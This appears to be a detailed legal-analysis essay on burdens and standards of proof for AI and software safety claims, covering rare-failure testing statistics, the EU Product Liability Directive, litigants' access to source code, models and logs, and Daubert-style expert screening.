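If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, which matches the civil standard. If wrongly clearing the system is nine times as bad as wrongly condemning it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The adjudicator should condemn a system that is 85% likely to be safe, because the 15% chance that it is unsafe exceeds that threshold. Criminal law treats wrongful conviction as the worse mistake. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 0.9.

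It is sensible to assume that C1 and C2 are equal when the dispute is over money. Whichever way the jury gets Ruiz's case wrong, one side loses roughly the amount in dispute. The assumption is much less plausible when the decision is whether millions of people may keep using a system. C2 then includes the harm to everyone the system might injure, and C1 includes the loss to everyone who would have benefited from it.

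*Burden of Proof*, an article on how demanding legal standards of proof should be, compares setting them to deciding on medical treatment. A doctor considers how likely the patient is to be ill, how much the treatment would help a sick patient, and how much it would harm a healthy one. It would therefore be absurd to require the same probability of illness for an aspirin as for an amputation.

Courts nevertheless have reasons not to set a new threshold for every product. They would have to estimate the harm from both kinds of mistake, and the parties would dispute those estimates as hard as they dispute the facts. A threshold of 0.5 also minimises the expected number of wrong decisions, whatever mix of cases comes to court. Finally, the formula above counts the harm from mistakes but not the benefits of correct decisions, such as encouraging other companies to be careful.

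### When each part is likely but the whole is not

Ruiz's claim about the website has several elements, including that the statement was false and that she relied on it. Suppose the evidence makes each of these two elements 70% likely, and the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Ruiz has met the civil standard on each of these elements, but her claim as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true. Evidence scholars call this the conjunction problem.

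Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, argue that the problem matters little. They read most American jury instructions as making proof of every element necessary for a verdict, without saying that it is sufficient. Jurors can therefore accept each element and still reject the claim as a whole. They also point out that elements are rarely independent. In Ruiz's design claim, for example, the chance that the software was defective might be 0.7. If it was, the chance that the defect caused her crash might be 0.9, because ignoring parked vehicles is the sort of fault that makes a car hit one. The combined probability is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so she wins.

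*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) would have the jury apply the civil standard as a ratio between the probabilities of the two sides' accounts, instead of an absolute threshold of 0.5. In the website example, Ruiz's account has a probability of 0.49. The two likeliest rival accounts are that the statement was false but she did not rely on it, and that she relied on it but it was true. Each has a probability of only 0.21, so her account is more probable than any single rival. The worry is that she can win even though her account is more likely than not to be false, because the rival accounts have a combined probability of 0.51.

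Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, say that courts ask which side's story makes more sense, based on how coherent it is and how much of the evidence it covers. Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, defend this theory against several rivals. But a story with two doubtful parts is still doubtful, and Schwartz and Sober replied that the theory does not avoid this conjunction problem. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, agrees that the problem affects both this theory and probabilism, but doesn't think it seriously threatens accuracy.

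*Common Sense on Standards of Proof* proposes that jurors should start with no belief either way and leave some belief uncommitted if the evidence is poor. They would then compare their belief in a fact with their disbelief. A juror who is 40% committed to Ruiz's version and 20% to the carmaker's, with the rest undecided, would find for Ruiz. This seems close to how people think about thin evidence, but it also lets a party with thin evidence win if the other side has even less.

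The dispute is mostly theoretical, since jurors rarely multiply probabilities. Schwartz and Sober knew of no study showing that the problem leads juries to award damages to people who don't deserve them. But they concede that verdict forms listing separate questions make the law more ambiguous. An outsider who sees that jurors answered "yes" to every question cannot be sure that they thought the whole claim was likely.

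### A claim that neither side can prove

Suppose a developer says its AI agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses, and its evidence is 10,000 tests with no harmful actions. A much worse agent could easily have passed the same tests.

If the true rate of harmful actions is r, the chance that one test is clean is 1 − r, and the chance that 10,000 independent tests are all clean is (1 − r) multiplied by itself 10,000 times:

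| True rate of harmful actions | Chance that all 10,000 tests are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 30 in 100,000 | 5% |

When a run of tests produces no failures, statisticians often report a 95% upper bound, the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so for 10,000 clean tests it is about 3 in 10,000, or 30 times the rate the developer claims. On a service with a million uses a day, the claimed rate would mean at most 10 harmful actions a day, and the upper bound would mean about 300.

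The tests don't prove the developer's claim, but a challenger can't use them to disprove it, because the agent did nothing harmful in any of them. The outcome therefore depends only on who has the burden of proof. The developer wins if a buyer who sues has to show that the claim is false, but loses if it has to show that the claim is true. The developer would also have difficulty under the FTC's reasonable-basis rule.

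After 10,000 clean tests, the developer's claim would remain unproven even at a 50% confidence level, which a lawyer might propose in place of 95% because civil courts require only "more likely than not". The 50% upper bound is about 7 in 100,000, seven times the claimed rate. A confidence level is also not the probability that a claim is true. To get that probability, the adjudicator must also judge how plausible the claim was before the tests. For example, someone who initially considered rates of 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100,000 equally likely would, after 10,000 clean tests, raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to only about 52%.

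The developer needs about 300,000 clean tests (3 divided by 0.00001) to bring the 95% bound down to 1 in 100,000. If one test goes wrong, the developer needs about 474,000 tests in total. A developer with automated tests may be able to run that many. A claim of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million clean tests, and a person or a program must check each result for harm.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, that one result does not affect another, that the checker notices every harmful action, and that the system does not change afterwards. The first assumption is the easiest to attack. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind that the developer never tested, such as users deliberately trying to misuse the agent, and 1 in 100 of those ends in harm. The overall rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, ten times what the developer claims, no matter how many tests on the other 99% ended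 without harm.

Records of real use are better evidence on this point. A service with a million uses a day reaches 300,000 uses in about seven hours, although ordinary logs may not show which uses caused harm. The developer holds those logs, which is one reason people argue about who should bear the burden of proof.

### How the burden differs between regimes

| Setting | Who has to persuade | If the evidence is unclear |
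|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US injury suit | The injured person | The developer wins |
| US drug approval | The drug company | The drug stays off the market |
| Court review of an agency's finding | The party attacking the finding | The finding usually stands |

In the United States, a drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse approval if the company's tests do not show that the drug is safe for its proposed use. To prove effectiveness, the company needs what the law calls "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. This has traditionally meant two trials, though the law also allows one trial with confirmatory evidence. An applicant for a nuclear licence also bears the burden of proof.

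A drug company has to prove safety to get a drug approved, but it doesn't have to prove that rare harms never happen. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that reaction is still about 1 in 1,000. The FDA accepts some of this uncertainty and weighs known risks against benefits, so it can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects. When caution delays a good drug, patients who would have benefited go without it in the meantime. A patient who later sues over an injury generally has the usual burden of proof, even though the company had to prove safety for approval.

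When a company challenges an agency's finding in court, the judges usually review the finding rather than decide the question afresh. In many federal cases they ask whether it is supported by "substantial evidence", which means evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. A finding can meet this standard even if the judges would have decided the other way. The term has a different meaning in drug law. In 2024 the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies about what an ambiguous law means, but that did not end their deference on facts.

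Suppose an agency judge hears two credible engineers and believes the one who says a system is unsafe. A court will probably uphold that finding, but it would probably also have upheld the opposite finding on the same evidence. A headline saying the court "agreed" the system was unsafe would be misleading.

Judges do check the agency's reasoning. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside federal regulators' decision to drop a requirement that cars have automatic seat belts or airbags, because the regulators had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. The Court did not decide how many lives airbags would save. State courts can be less deferential. California judges sometimes reweigh the evidence if a decision takes away an established right. This could matter to Tesla's challenge to the order over the name "Autopilot".

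### The EU's new rules on disclosure and presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, takes a middle course. It counts software as a product and covers products first marketed from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but two articles make this easier.

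Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present its evidence in an understandable form, so a company might have to do more than hand over raw logs. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants.

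Article 10 then tells courts to presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The lawmakers' example is a glass bottle that explodes.

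If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

A broader presumption also applies if, even after disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The explanatory text published by the Council of the EU gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and says that claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show such difficulties.

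The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A company that still controls its software cannot escape liability merely by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

Suppose Ruiz had bought her car in Germany in 2027. She shows the court her injuries, the website and photographs of the parked truck, and asks for the car's logs. If the court orders disclosure and the carmaker refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. Hitting a parked truck is typical of a car that cannot detect parked trucks, so the court may also presume that the defect caused her injuries. The carmaker then has to produce evidence that the system worked or that something else caused the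 crash, such as Ruiz pressing the accelerator. If it produces none, Ruiz wins, but because the judgment is based on the carmaker's failure to produce evidence, other drivers learn little about whether the software works.

The presumption for complex cases will help claimants more in some countries than in others. The Council's text says that national standards often require a high degree of probability. In those countries, having to show only that a defect is "likely" lowers the burden of proof considerably. The presumption may change less in Ireland, where civil claimants already have to show only that something is more likely than not.

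The directive also depends on national laws, and many governments have been slow to write them. By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its law, and about a third of member states had published drafts (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A separate EU proposal on liability for AI will not fill any gaps, because the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products. Its final report is not due until late 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

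### Should developers have to prove that their systems are safe?

The main argument for shifting the burden is that the developer has the evidence or could get it most easily. It can run 300,000 tests on its own system, while Ruiz needs its permission to run even one. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how people who challenge AI systems cannot justify a request for evidence without already having some, while the company does not have to provide any until they justify the request. Under the usual rule, a developer that never looks for a problem may be better off in court than one that looks and finds it. If the developer lost whenever the evidence was missing, it would have a reason to keep good logs and to test for the failures that matter.

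If an unsafe system could do enormous damage, the consequences of a wrong decision also favor putting the burden of proof on the developer. But shifting the burden does less than it may seem to. If the developer has to prove safety only to the civil standard, the outcome changes only when the evidence is balanced or missing. A system that is 60% likely to be safe still passes. To apply the 0.1 threshold from the earlier calculation, the law would have to require the developer to show that its system is at least 90% likely to be safe, which is close to the criminal standard.

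The first objection to a strict rule is that it is very hard to prove that something rarely happens. Large companies could pay for hundreds of thousands of tests more easily than their smaller rivals, so the rule might protect the companies it was meant to discipline from competition. It would also block or delay some safe systems. If a driver-assistance feature prevents more crashes than it causes, keeping it off the road while its maker gathers proof will lead to more deaths, and no one will know which deaths the delay caused.

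Companies also worry about weak claims, because a defendant that has to disprove a defect may settle when disproving it costs more than paying. Jones Day, a law firm that advises manufacturers, warns that the EU's presumptions might significantly erode the principle that the claimant proves the case. The Council's text says the aim is to share risk fairly "while avoiding a reversal" of the burden of proof. Whether the presumptions stay within that aim depends largely on how readily judges accept that a case is too difficult for the claimant to prove. If they accept this whenever a product contains AI, presumptions meant as an exception could become the norm.

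Giving challengers better access to the evidence would meet part of the case for shifting the burden of proof, without making every developer prove a negative. It would not help in the example of the 10,000 clean tests, because nobody has the missing evidence. One side has to lose, and it seems fairer that the developer should if it chose to advertise a precise failure rate, since it could have waited for the tests or claimed less. But such a rule would give developers even more reason not to publish numbers.

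## Who gets to examine the system

Ana Ruiz knows that her car hit a parked truck, but not whether the software detected the truck, whether the carmaker had seen the same failure in its own tests, or whether a later update fixed it. The carmaker can look all of this up. If Ruiz can't, her only evidence is one crash, which the carmaker can blame on her, the light or bad luck. Because she has the burden of proof, she will probably lose even if the software routinely fails to detect parked vehicles.

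Outsiders can sometimes test a claim by using the product, as testers apparently did with Workado's AI-text detector. A state can also subpoena material, as California has from OpenAI. But a private challenger usually needs the developer's cooperation when failures are rare, when the product has changed since the injury, or when the claim is about the company's internal practices.

### The circular request

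Cen and colleagues found that when a challenger asks a court for this kind of evidence, companies tend to reply that the challenger doesn't need it, because published descriptions of the method are enough, existing studies show that the system works, or a human made the final decision. Companies also argue that handing it over would cost too much or expose secrets, even if the challenger does need it. To show that the published descriptions are not enough, the challenger has to identify something they leave out, which often requires having already examined the system. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof".

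Derek Mobley says that screening software from Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. When his lawyers asked for the data Workday had used to check the tool for bias, Workday said the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The lawyers pointed out that Workday's fact sheet described statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted the company's word. Workday also claimed that attorney-client privilege covered its internal audits because its lawyers had directed them. A developer could try the same argument to keep its safety tests out of court.

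The researchers analyse 13 cases or groups of cases. They began with cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations and searched legal databases with AI tools. They included older, simpler programs because few lawsuits over modern AI have reached a final judgment.

This method can show which arguments companies make and how judges respond. The same few arguments recur in disputes over teachers' ratings, Canadian visas and health insurance. The method can't show how often courts refuse access, because the researchers were looking for disputes, and when a company hands over its records without objecting, there is rarely a ruling to find. The researchers also say that many of these claims fail or settle before trial, but so do nearly all civil claims. Only one of the 13 cases is a product-safety suit, over a child's death after TikTok recommended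 videos of a dangerous challenge, and it had not reached discovery.

Some challengers get the information they ask for. In Idaho, disabled people obtained the formula that had cut their care budgets, along with its weights and the data behind it. They also learned that the state had never tested the formula's accuracy.

### One DNA program, two answers

Crime laboratories use a program called TrueAllele to analyze samples that contain very little DNA or DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits the suspect with how well it fits an unrelated person. The developer, Cybergenetics, treats the program's source code, about 170,000 lines, as a trade secret.

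Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. A conventional analysis found a DNA profile that he would share with about 1 in 10,000 African Americans. The program TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer wanted the source code so she could question the developer about the program's accuracy. The trial judge ordered disclosure and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused to comply.

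In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. It held that Chubbs had to make a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary, even if a court order would keep it confidential. His expert had said that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it. The judges also noted that the defence had patents, articles and manuals, and that the lawyer seemed to understand the method, although understanding how a program should work does not show whether the programmers made a mistake.

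Slides by Cybergenetics (2022) list the results other methods gave on the same data. The likelihood ratios range from about ten thousand to more than a quintillion, with TrueAllele's the highest. All of them implicate Chubbs, who pleaded no contest in 2016. The spread shows how much the result depends on the choice of program. It does not show an error in TrueAllele, because different methods use different amounts of the information in a sample.

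Corey Pickett, whom New Jersey charged with a murder in 2017, made a similar request and won. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division also required him to show a particular need. It told trial judges to consider whether the request had a rational basis, how specific it was, how the court could protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had written 24 pages on what he wanted to examine and why. He asked to run the program as well as read it.

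The New Jersey judges were also much less impressed by the existing studies. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had conducted all 36, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. None of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the method. The judges used the phrase "house of cards" to describe how courts elsewhere had relied on Perlin's testimony and then on one another.

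Pickett had another advantage over Chubbs, because by then a federal judge had opened the code of a rival program, FST. New York City's medical examiner had developed FST and used it in thousands of prosecutions. Reviewers found that the program dropped a DNA location from its calculation when the frequencies of the variants measured there added up to more than 0.97. Such locations reveal little about who left the DNA, but weak evidence can still favour the defendant. FST's users did not know that the program did this, and the validation studies had not revealed it. The New Jersey judges accepted that FST overestimated the likelihood of guilt, but did not say by how much. The city phased the program out.

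The judges' other example, a program called STRmix, is weaker. They conceded that testing, not reading the code, had first revealed its errors, so testing can catch coding mistakes too. The program's developer, STRmix (2021), also complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed the software. FST is the better argument for reading code because its problem was still there after validation.

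Pickett's success was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's source code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. The courts that refused were applying several rules for admitting scientific evidence, so the choice of rule does not seem to explain the refusals. All three exceptions were among the more recent cases. Several courts relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling that had accepted validation studies as a substitute for the code, so the 21 refusals were not all independent judgments. Cybergenetics says it lets defendants test the program free of charge and has made the code available for inspection under a court's protective order.

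### A breath test and a secret risk score

New Jersey's judges had a precedent in *State v. Chun* (2008), in which the state's Supreme Court required the manufacturer Draeger to disclose the code of its Alcotest breath-testing machine. Independent reviewers found significant errors, but the court still allowed the machine's results, with conditions, so a review that finds mistakes does not necessarily keep a system's results out of court.

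A breath test is also easier to check from the outside, because someone can compare its reading with a blood sample. Nobody can look up the true likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture. The judges in *Pickett* thought this made the code more important.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a different approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges arising from a drive-by shooting, and a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge cited the COMPAS scores among other factors in sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed the factors it used to calculate the scores. Loomis argued that this kept him from challenging their scientific validity.

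The court allowed the score because Loomis could check the information about him that went into it, dispute the result, and read a public guide to the program. It also relied on studies from other states that had found COMPAS reasonably accurate. It required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population. These warnings are useful, but a defendant who can correct a wrong date in his criminal record still can't find out whether the formula gives that record too much weight.

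### Seven kinds of access

Most disputes concern the model, its data or the company's records. Cen and colleagues add the means of using them, and count seven things that a developer usually has and a challenger lacks. In Ruiz's case they would be:

| Kind of access | What Ruiz could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model | Run the driving software on scenes with parked trucks |
| Data | Check whether its training footage included such scenes |
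| Documentation | Read the design decisions and test reports |
| Logs from real use | See how often other cars failed to react |
| Expertise | Have an engineer interpret the results |
| Computing power | Simulate thousands of approaches to a truck |
| Infrastructure | Use simulators and analysis tools like the carmaker's |

The researchers' most useful idea is that one kind of access can often replace another. If the carmaker won't release its software, it could let Ruiz's engineer run the software on the company's simulator and read the internal test reports. The engineer might learn as much about how the software handles parked trucks as she would from having a copy, and the carmaker would risk less.

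However, a substitute must let examiners answer the same question. Workday agreed to hand over data it had used to train one of its models, but withheld the records of who had applied and what happened to them. Only those records can show whether the model rejected older people more often.

Sometimes an expert can't verify a system's results even with extensive access to it. Houston's school district used a secret statistical model to decide which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers' expert examined some of the code under a protective order. He still couldn't reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on data about all the others. The judge said the right remedy was to overturn the policy and keep the trade secrets protected, and the district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. This protected the teachers but didn't establish whether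 the scores were accurate.

### A test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for deciding what access to order. In step 1, the judge compares what each side has under the seven headings. The request fails if the challenger could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.

In step 2, the judge works out the least access that would let the challenger reproduce the elements of the legal claim. This is the baseline. A request for something different passes if

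benefit of the requested access / risk of the requested access ≥ benefit of the baseline access / risk of the baseline access.

"Benefit" means roughly what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. "Risk" is what the developer might lose, allowing for how likely the loss is. With invented figures, Ruiz's options might look like this:

| Request | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
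|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tests with parked vehicles (baseline) | $2 million | $100,000 | 20 | Passes |
| Anonymous logs of similar incidents | $3 million | $100,000 | 30 | Passes |
| A full copy of the software and model | $50 million | $5 million | 10 | Fails |

In step 3, the carmaker can propose an alternative, such as a secure room or a different mix of evidence. The judge should accept it only if it would serve Ruiz's purpose equally well and have at least as good a ratio. The carmaker could also keep everything secret and let the jury infer that the evidence would have hurt its case. That inference resembles the presumption of a defect under the EU's new disclosure rules. Confidentiality counts as a risk in step 2 but does not automatically defeat a request.

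The baseline is a good idea because it means anyone with a recognised legal claim should get some access. The arithmetic is less convincing. Ruiz's request for a full copy fails because the baseline is so safe, even though the benefit is ten times the risk. Measuring benefit by replacement cost also favours expensive things over informative ones. A model that cost $1 billion to train may reveal less about a crash than one engineer's email. The developer knows most about the risks and has a reason to exaggerate them.

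Step 1 also brings back part of the circular problem. To decide whether Ruiz could prove her case with the carmaker's evidence, the judge has to guess what that evidence contains.

Judges can reduce the guesswork by ordering a small sample first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case from the early 2000s, the court ordered the company to restore some of its backup tapes to see whether they held useful emails, before deciding about the rest. It then made the employee pay part of the cost. A judge could let Ruiz's engineer run 100 tests before deciding whether to allow 10,000.

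### Why developers refuse, and what courts can do

Some of the developers' reasons are good. Perlin said that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele and that competitors could easily copy it from the source code. An AI company has even more to lose, since anyone who steals a copy of a model can run it without the company's safeguards. A list of prompts that defeat those safeguards could also help people misuse the model.

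Courts usually protect confidential material with a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. The order can exclude anyone who works for a competitor, and the court can punish violations as contempt. The terms of the order matter. In *Pickett*, the prosecution offered to let Adams see the code at its office under supervision, taking only handwritten notes. It also wanted automatic liability of $1 million for mishandling the material, and $3 million of insurance. At Perlin's own estimate of ten lines an hour, reading the code would have taken about eight and a half years. The judges pointed out that a federal court in California, which handles some of the most valuable patent disputes in the world, has a model order that lets experts print portions of code and sets no financial penalty.

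For more sensitive material, experts can work in a secure room, as they did with Toyota's throttle software. The developer can also offer query access, which lets an expert submit inputs and record the outputs without holding a copy of the model. This suits AI well, but the developer may see every input the expert submits. A neutral examiner who works for the court could keep both sides' secrets. The parties would still have to agree on what to test, and an examiner can easily miss a fault that nobody thought to look for.

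Cost can be a real obstacle to examining a system, but sometimes the company creates that obstacle. Michigan once used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. State auditors later reviewed more than 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93% did not involve fraud. When the accused sued the system's contractors, the state agency proposed to produce records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning it. The contractors' lawyers thought a single database query would do. The judge wanted to hear from technical staff before deciding whether it would, but refused to let the agency treat the most laborious method as the default.

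### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, which they say ChatGPT sometimes reproduces. The dispute is about copyright, but finding out how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice would require much the same evidence.

Examiners' work is less secure when the developer controls the machines they use. OpenAI first let the newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024, after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer rely on it to trace their articles.

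The newspapers also learned that OpenAI had not been preserving all of ChatGPT's output logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs of chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" to protect conversations with chatbots. The general duty to keep new logs ended that September, under an agreement between the two sides.

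Judge Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI said it was "unaware of any court ordering wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected that approach in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

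The National Law Review lists three safeguards that persuaded Judge Wang: a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. OpenAI said the newspapers could search the logs but could copy or print only directly relevant material, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs*.

Examiners need access to the whole sample because they can't calculate a rate from the relevant conversations alone, or check whether OpenAI's search missed any. If a chatbot does something harmful in 1 of every million conversations, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples. That could be far better evidence for or against a developer's claim about rare failures than a few alarming screenshots.

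But a sample can only represent the logs it came from. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Logs from after the change could make the earlier system look better than it was. In July the newspapers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, alleging that it broke court orders and failed to preserve other logs (The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026)). If the missing logs differ from the rest, even a very large sample of the remaining logs will give the wrong rate.

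### Models that change, vary and cost money to run

Reading source code, which mattered so much in *Pickett*, would reveal less about a chatbot. Programmers write the code that trains and runs a language model, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. A challenger therefore usually needs to run the model, and it has to be the right version.

Developers replace models within months, while a lawsuit can take years. Keeping the old model is not enough to reproduce its answers, which also depend on hidden instructions, filters, settings and any search engine it can consult. In the newspapers' case, the search data that Microsoft's Bing had supplied to OpenAI no longer existed, because Bing updates its index constantly. A company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but by then it may already have changed several parts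 of the system.

Cen and colleagues give an example of why old versions of a model matter. A developer might say that its model reproduced an article merely by predicting common journalistic phrases. The publisher could test this by comparing models released before and after the article appeared. If only the later models can reproduce it, prediction is a poor explanation. If the developer has retired the earlier models, it might offer a search of the training data instead.

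Even the right version of the model may give different answers to the same question. One dangerous reply shows that the model can produce it, but not how often, and failing to reproduce it proves little. An examiner would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a reply that the model gives 1 time in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for the 10,000 clean tests.

Comparing two versions of a system takes far more conversations than testing one. Suppose a developer says that an update halved the rate of dangerous replies, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A tester would need about 47,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A person or a program must then judge all 94,000 replies. The developer may be able to do this overnight with its own machines and grading software. A family suing over a death would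 have to pay for each conversation, and could run the test only if the company still offered the old version and allowed them to test it.

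## How expert evidence is screened, and how well judges and jurors weigh it

Suppose Ana Ruiz's engineer does get to run the carmaker's software, and concludes that it ignores parked trucks at high speed. The carmaker's engineer runs the same software and disagrees. The judge first decides whether each engineer may testify before the jury. Then jurors who may know nothing about engineering have to decide which one to believe.

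### From *Frye* to Rule 702

For much of the twentieth century, American courts mainly asked whether other experts accepted a method. The test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case in Washington, D.C. James Frye's lawyers wanted an expert to testify that Frye's blood pressure showed he was telling the truth when he denied the killing. The appeals court refused, because this early lie detector had not yet gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The *Frye* test spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but it can keep out a sound new method and let in a poor one that a whole profession uses.

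In 1993 the US Supreme Court dropped *Frye* for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The families of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal and test-tube studies, on the drug's chemical structure, and on their own unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The Court told judges to examine an expert's reasoning for themselves and suggested five factors, which it said were not a checklist. For Ruiz's engineer they would mean roughly this:

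| *Daubert* factor | Question for Ruiz's engineer |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test the theory, and has | Did you run the software on scenes with parked trucks? |
| Peer review and publication | Have other engineers checked your method? |
| Known or potential error rate | How often does your test blame the software wrongly? |
| Standards for using the method | Did you fix the speeds, distances and lighting in advance? |
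| General acceptance | Do other engineers test driver assistance this way? |

The first factor is often called falsifiability, the idea that a claim is scientific only if evidence could show it to be false. The families' experts also failed the new test when the case went back to the appeals court.

In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge could exclude experts because there was "too great an analytical gap" between their data and their opinions. Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022) counts that phrase among the most quoted in this area of law. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked for about eight years, developed lung cancer after years of reaching into transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with chemicals called PCBs. To link his cancer to PCBs, his experts cited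 studies in which researchers injected massive doses of them into infant mice, which then developed a different cancer. They also cited four studies of people, but the researchers in one had declined to link the deaths to PCBs, and another did not mention PCBs. An expert who tested a chatbot only on exam questions and then testified about its effect on suicidal teenagers would leave the same kind of gap.

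*Joiner* also held that appeals courts may overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, even when excluding the expert ends the case. Two judges can therefore disagree about whether to admit the same engineer's testimony, and both rulings may survive an appeal.

In the Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), a family sued over a burst tyre that had caused a fatal crash. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, relied on his experience and a visual inspection of the tyre, which was brief and took place an hour before his deposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Raises Bar on Trial Experts*. The appeals court thought that only "scientific" testimony needed screening, but the Supreme Court extended screening to every kind of expert. It said that an expert must show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in ordinary professional work. By that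 standard, an AI safety researcher who would want 300,000 tests before publishing a claim should not testify to it after only 50.

The next change, in 2023, responded to judges who were not applying the rules. Since 2000, Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, has required experts to have enough data and to apply a reliable method reliably. Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts amendments for the committee on evidence rules, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that many courts treated failures to meet these requirements as a question of weight. The jury then heard the opinion and had to decide how far to discount it.

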